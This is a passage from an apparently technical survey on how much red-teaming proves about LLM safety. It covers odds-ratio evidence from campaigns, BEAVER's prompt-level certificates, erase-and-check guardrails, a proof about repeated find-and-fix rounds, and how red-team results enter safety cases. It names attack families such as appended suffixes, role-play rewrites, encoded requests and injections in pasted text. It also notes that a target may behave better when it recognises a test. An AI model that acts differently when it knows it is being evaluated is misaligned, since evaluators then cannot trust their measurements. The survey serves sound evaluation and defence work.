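A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe target and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one failed campaign reduces the odds by a factor of nine. If an unsafe target failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 tests, all passed by the target,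 to reduce the odds by the same factor.

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.85, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Both campaigns have the same success rate against an unsafe target, so we can't tell from that rate alone which one is more informative. A developer can estimate $q_1$ by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never use them to report this rate. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. The estimate of $q_1$ will also be too high if the real target behaves better when it recognizes a test.

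Even when the prompts are fixed, it can be unclear whether a rate of harm counts prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that can draw a harmful answer is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of answers that were harmful matters more to users, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

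### Certificates for a named set of prompts

Some methods give firmer guarantees by stating exactly which prompts they cover. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a rule, such as not containing a leaked email address. An automatic checker, called an oracle, decides whether each reply satisfies the rule.

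BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished reply and extends it by every possible next token, using the model's probabilities. When a reply is complete, the oracle checks it. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.60, forbidden replies 0.25 and unfinished ones 0.15, the probability of an acceptable reply is between 0.60 and 0.75. These limits are valid whenever the search stops, and further search only tightens them.

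The researchers call a prompt "risky" if the model's reply breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, and "safe" otherwise. In the example above, BEAVER would certify the prompt as risky because the upper limit of 0.75 is below 0.90. If the limits fall on either side of 0.90, the prompt stays "open". On a test for toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as repeated sampling did, with fewer runs of the model. Repeated sampling is less efficient because it keeps producing the same likely replies.

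To extend the guarantee beyond single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a specified distribution for each task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with one of 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts. An exact binomial interval gives a lower limit on the share of prompts in the whole distribution that are risky. For leaked email addresses, that limit was at least 42%, with 95% confidence, for each of the five open-weight models tested.

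These results show clearly that the models are unsafe on those prompts, but the evidence for safety is weaker. On the toxicity task, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 undecided ones, so the risky share of the sample is somewhere between 18% and 53%. Even a "safe" prompt can produce toxic text up to 10% of the time. A different method, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute to Nazeri and colleagues (2026), sets only a lower limit on the probability of harmful content, so it can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

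All of BEAVER's guarantees depend on the model's exact weights, the specified prompts, the oracle and a sampling temperature of 1. The replies were at most 16 or 32 tokens long, far shorter than most harmful answers, and longer replies take more computation to verify. A developer who changed the temperature or fine-tuned the model would need to repeat the verification.

Guarantees for guardrails, the filters placed around a model, depend on similar conditions. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a method called erase-and-check. In its simplest form, it handles attackers who add tokens to the end of a harmful request. The guardrail deletes tokens from the end, one at a time up to some maximum, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker added no more tokens than the maximum, one version is the original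 request, so the guardrail catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught that request alone. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request as role-play.

An evaluator can use recall to measure how much a certificate's conditions limit its coverage, by counting how many sampled real attacks meet those conditions. If only 8% consist of a plain request plus a short added string, the erase-and-check guarantee applies to at most 8% of real attacks, however strong it is for those.

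### When finding and fixing attacks is enough

A developer can test and repair a system over many rounds. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this process will eventually protect the system against every attack on a finite list, with probability 1, if three conditions hold. Every unrepaired attack must have at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being discovered in each round, the developer must repair each discovered attack by the next round, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs.

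The proof is short. The probability that a particular attack is still unrepaired after $t$ rounds is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For $N$ attacks, the probability that any remain is therefore at most $N(1-\varepsilon)^t$. To reduce this to $\delta$, it is enough to run

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds. With 1,000 kinds of attack, a 1% chance of discovering each one per round and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 991 rounds. With a million kinds and the same chance of discovery, it takes only 1,682. Reducing the chance of discovery to 0.1% has a much larger effect and makes both numbers ten times as high.

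This result is the best argument that red-teaming can do more than describe the past. It doesn't depend on how often attackers use each kind of attack, so a sudden shift to encoded requests would do no damage once the developer had fixed the vulnerability to them. It holds even if the red team strongly prefers some attacks, as long as it never completely stops looking for the others.

Low recall matters for the discovery condition. A red team that never writes encoded requests has an $\varepsilon$ of zero for that family, and running more rounds won't change that. Majumdar and Chavan warn that a more varied set of attacks doesn't establish that the condition holds. A developer could satisfy it for a known list of attack types by reserving part of every round for each type, as long as the prompts were good enough to reveal the weakness. That wouldn't help with types missing from the list.

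Counting every wording as a separate attack would also make the time limit useless, because there are too many for each to have a reasonable chance of being found. The result is practical only if a repair protects against a whole family. Majumdar and Chavan extend their analysis to such repairs, but whether safety training generalizes that far is an empirical question. Damianakis and Psounis describe a discouraging case. Models trained with SecAlign on two simple types of attack appeared to resist stronger attacks they hadn't seen, but adaptive attackers later broke SecAlign's successor.

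Fixing one weakness can also undo earlier repairs or create new weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's account of training a model to recognize injections in tool results. Early versions of the model then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted. A developer should therefore rerun old attacks after each update and try related families of attacks to find new weaknesses.

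Verification takes many tests as well. For a model whose replies vary, Majumdar and Chavan define "protected" to mean that an attack's success rate is below a chosen threshold. Checking that each of 1,000 kinds of attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence for each, would take about three million tests, and the attack would have to fail in all of them.

The guarantee also weakens when new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because a model accepts longer inputs or gains new tools. Suppose the developer works through an endless list of attacks in order, repairing one per round. Every attack eventually gets repaired, but after any number of rounds an attacker can still succeed with the next one.

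Complete coverage may not be necessary if attacks cost the attacker more than they are worth. The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's model is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a level of spending and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The defender can deter the attacker by making weaknesses harder to find or by repairing a compromised system more quickly. Faster repair can limit the damage even if successful attacks remain just as likely, so a developer can reduce harm without raising recall.

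### Red-team evidence in a safety case

Developers increasingly bring their evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. For misuse, the argument is usually that safeguards keep the harm from attackers acceptably low. Kaur gives a rule for how strong the evidence must be. Let $L$ be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deployment is then worthwhile if the evidence multiplies those odds by no more than

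$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are even, those odds must fall by a factor of 100 to justify deployment. With $r = 0.5$, this takes 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. The tests must also represent real attacks, so the calculation applies only to the part of P that the red team covers.

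Uncovered attacks can account for most of the possible successes. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts at serious misuse a year, recall is 0.95, and testing has shown that covered attacks succeed at most 0.1% of the time. Covered attacks would then produce at most about 10 successes a year, and uncovered attacks up to 500. More tests on the covered families would barely lower that total. The developer needs evidence that the 500 uncovered attempts would also fail, or that something else would limit the harm.

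That evidence has to come from outside the red team's prompts. In its report, Google evaluates the coverage and the adversarial robustness of its misuse safeguards separately, and its mitigations include monitoring after launch and action against accounts. Monitoring could catch an attack that no red team tried, although a detector trained on the red team's prompts might miss it too.

Kaur suggests limiting how much confidence each piece of evidence in a safety case can add, so that developers can't claim more than all of the evidence together could support. This would discourage them from treating a large but narrow test as strong evidence about rare harms. But Kaur doubts the idea will work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

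A developer whose red team's prompts matched 285 of 300 real attacks could support this claim: "We drew 300 attacks at random from those logged in October 2026, after the red team had finished its prompts. The prompts covered 95% of them under our published matching rule (95% confidence interval: 92% to 97%). This figure doesn't include unlogged attacks or later changes in tactics, and we report the target's failure rate for each family separately."

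The same result would not support this one: "Our red-teaming covers 95% of attacks, so the model is safe from 95% of attackers."
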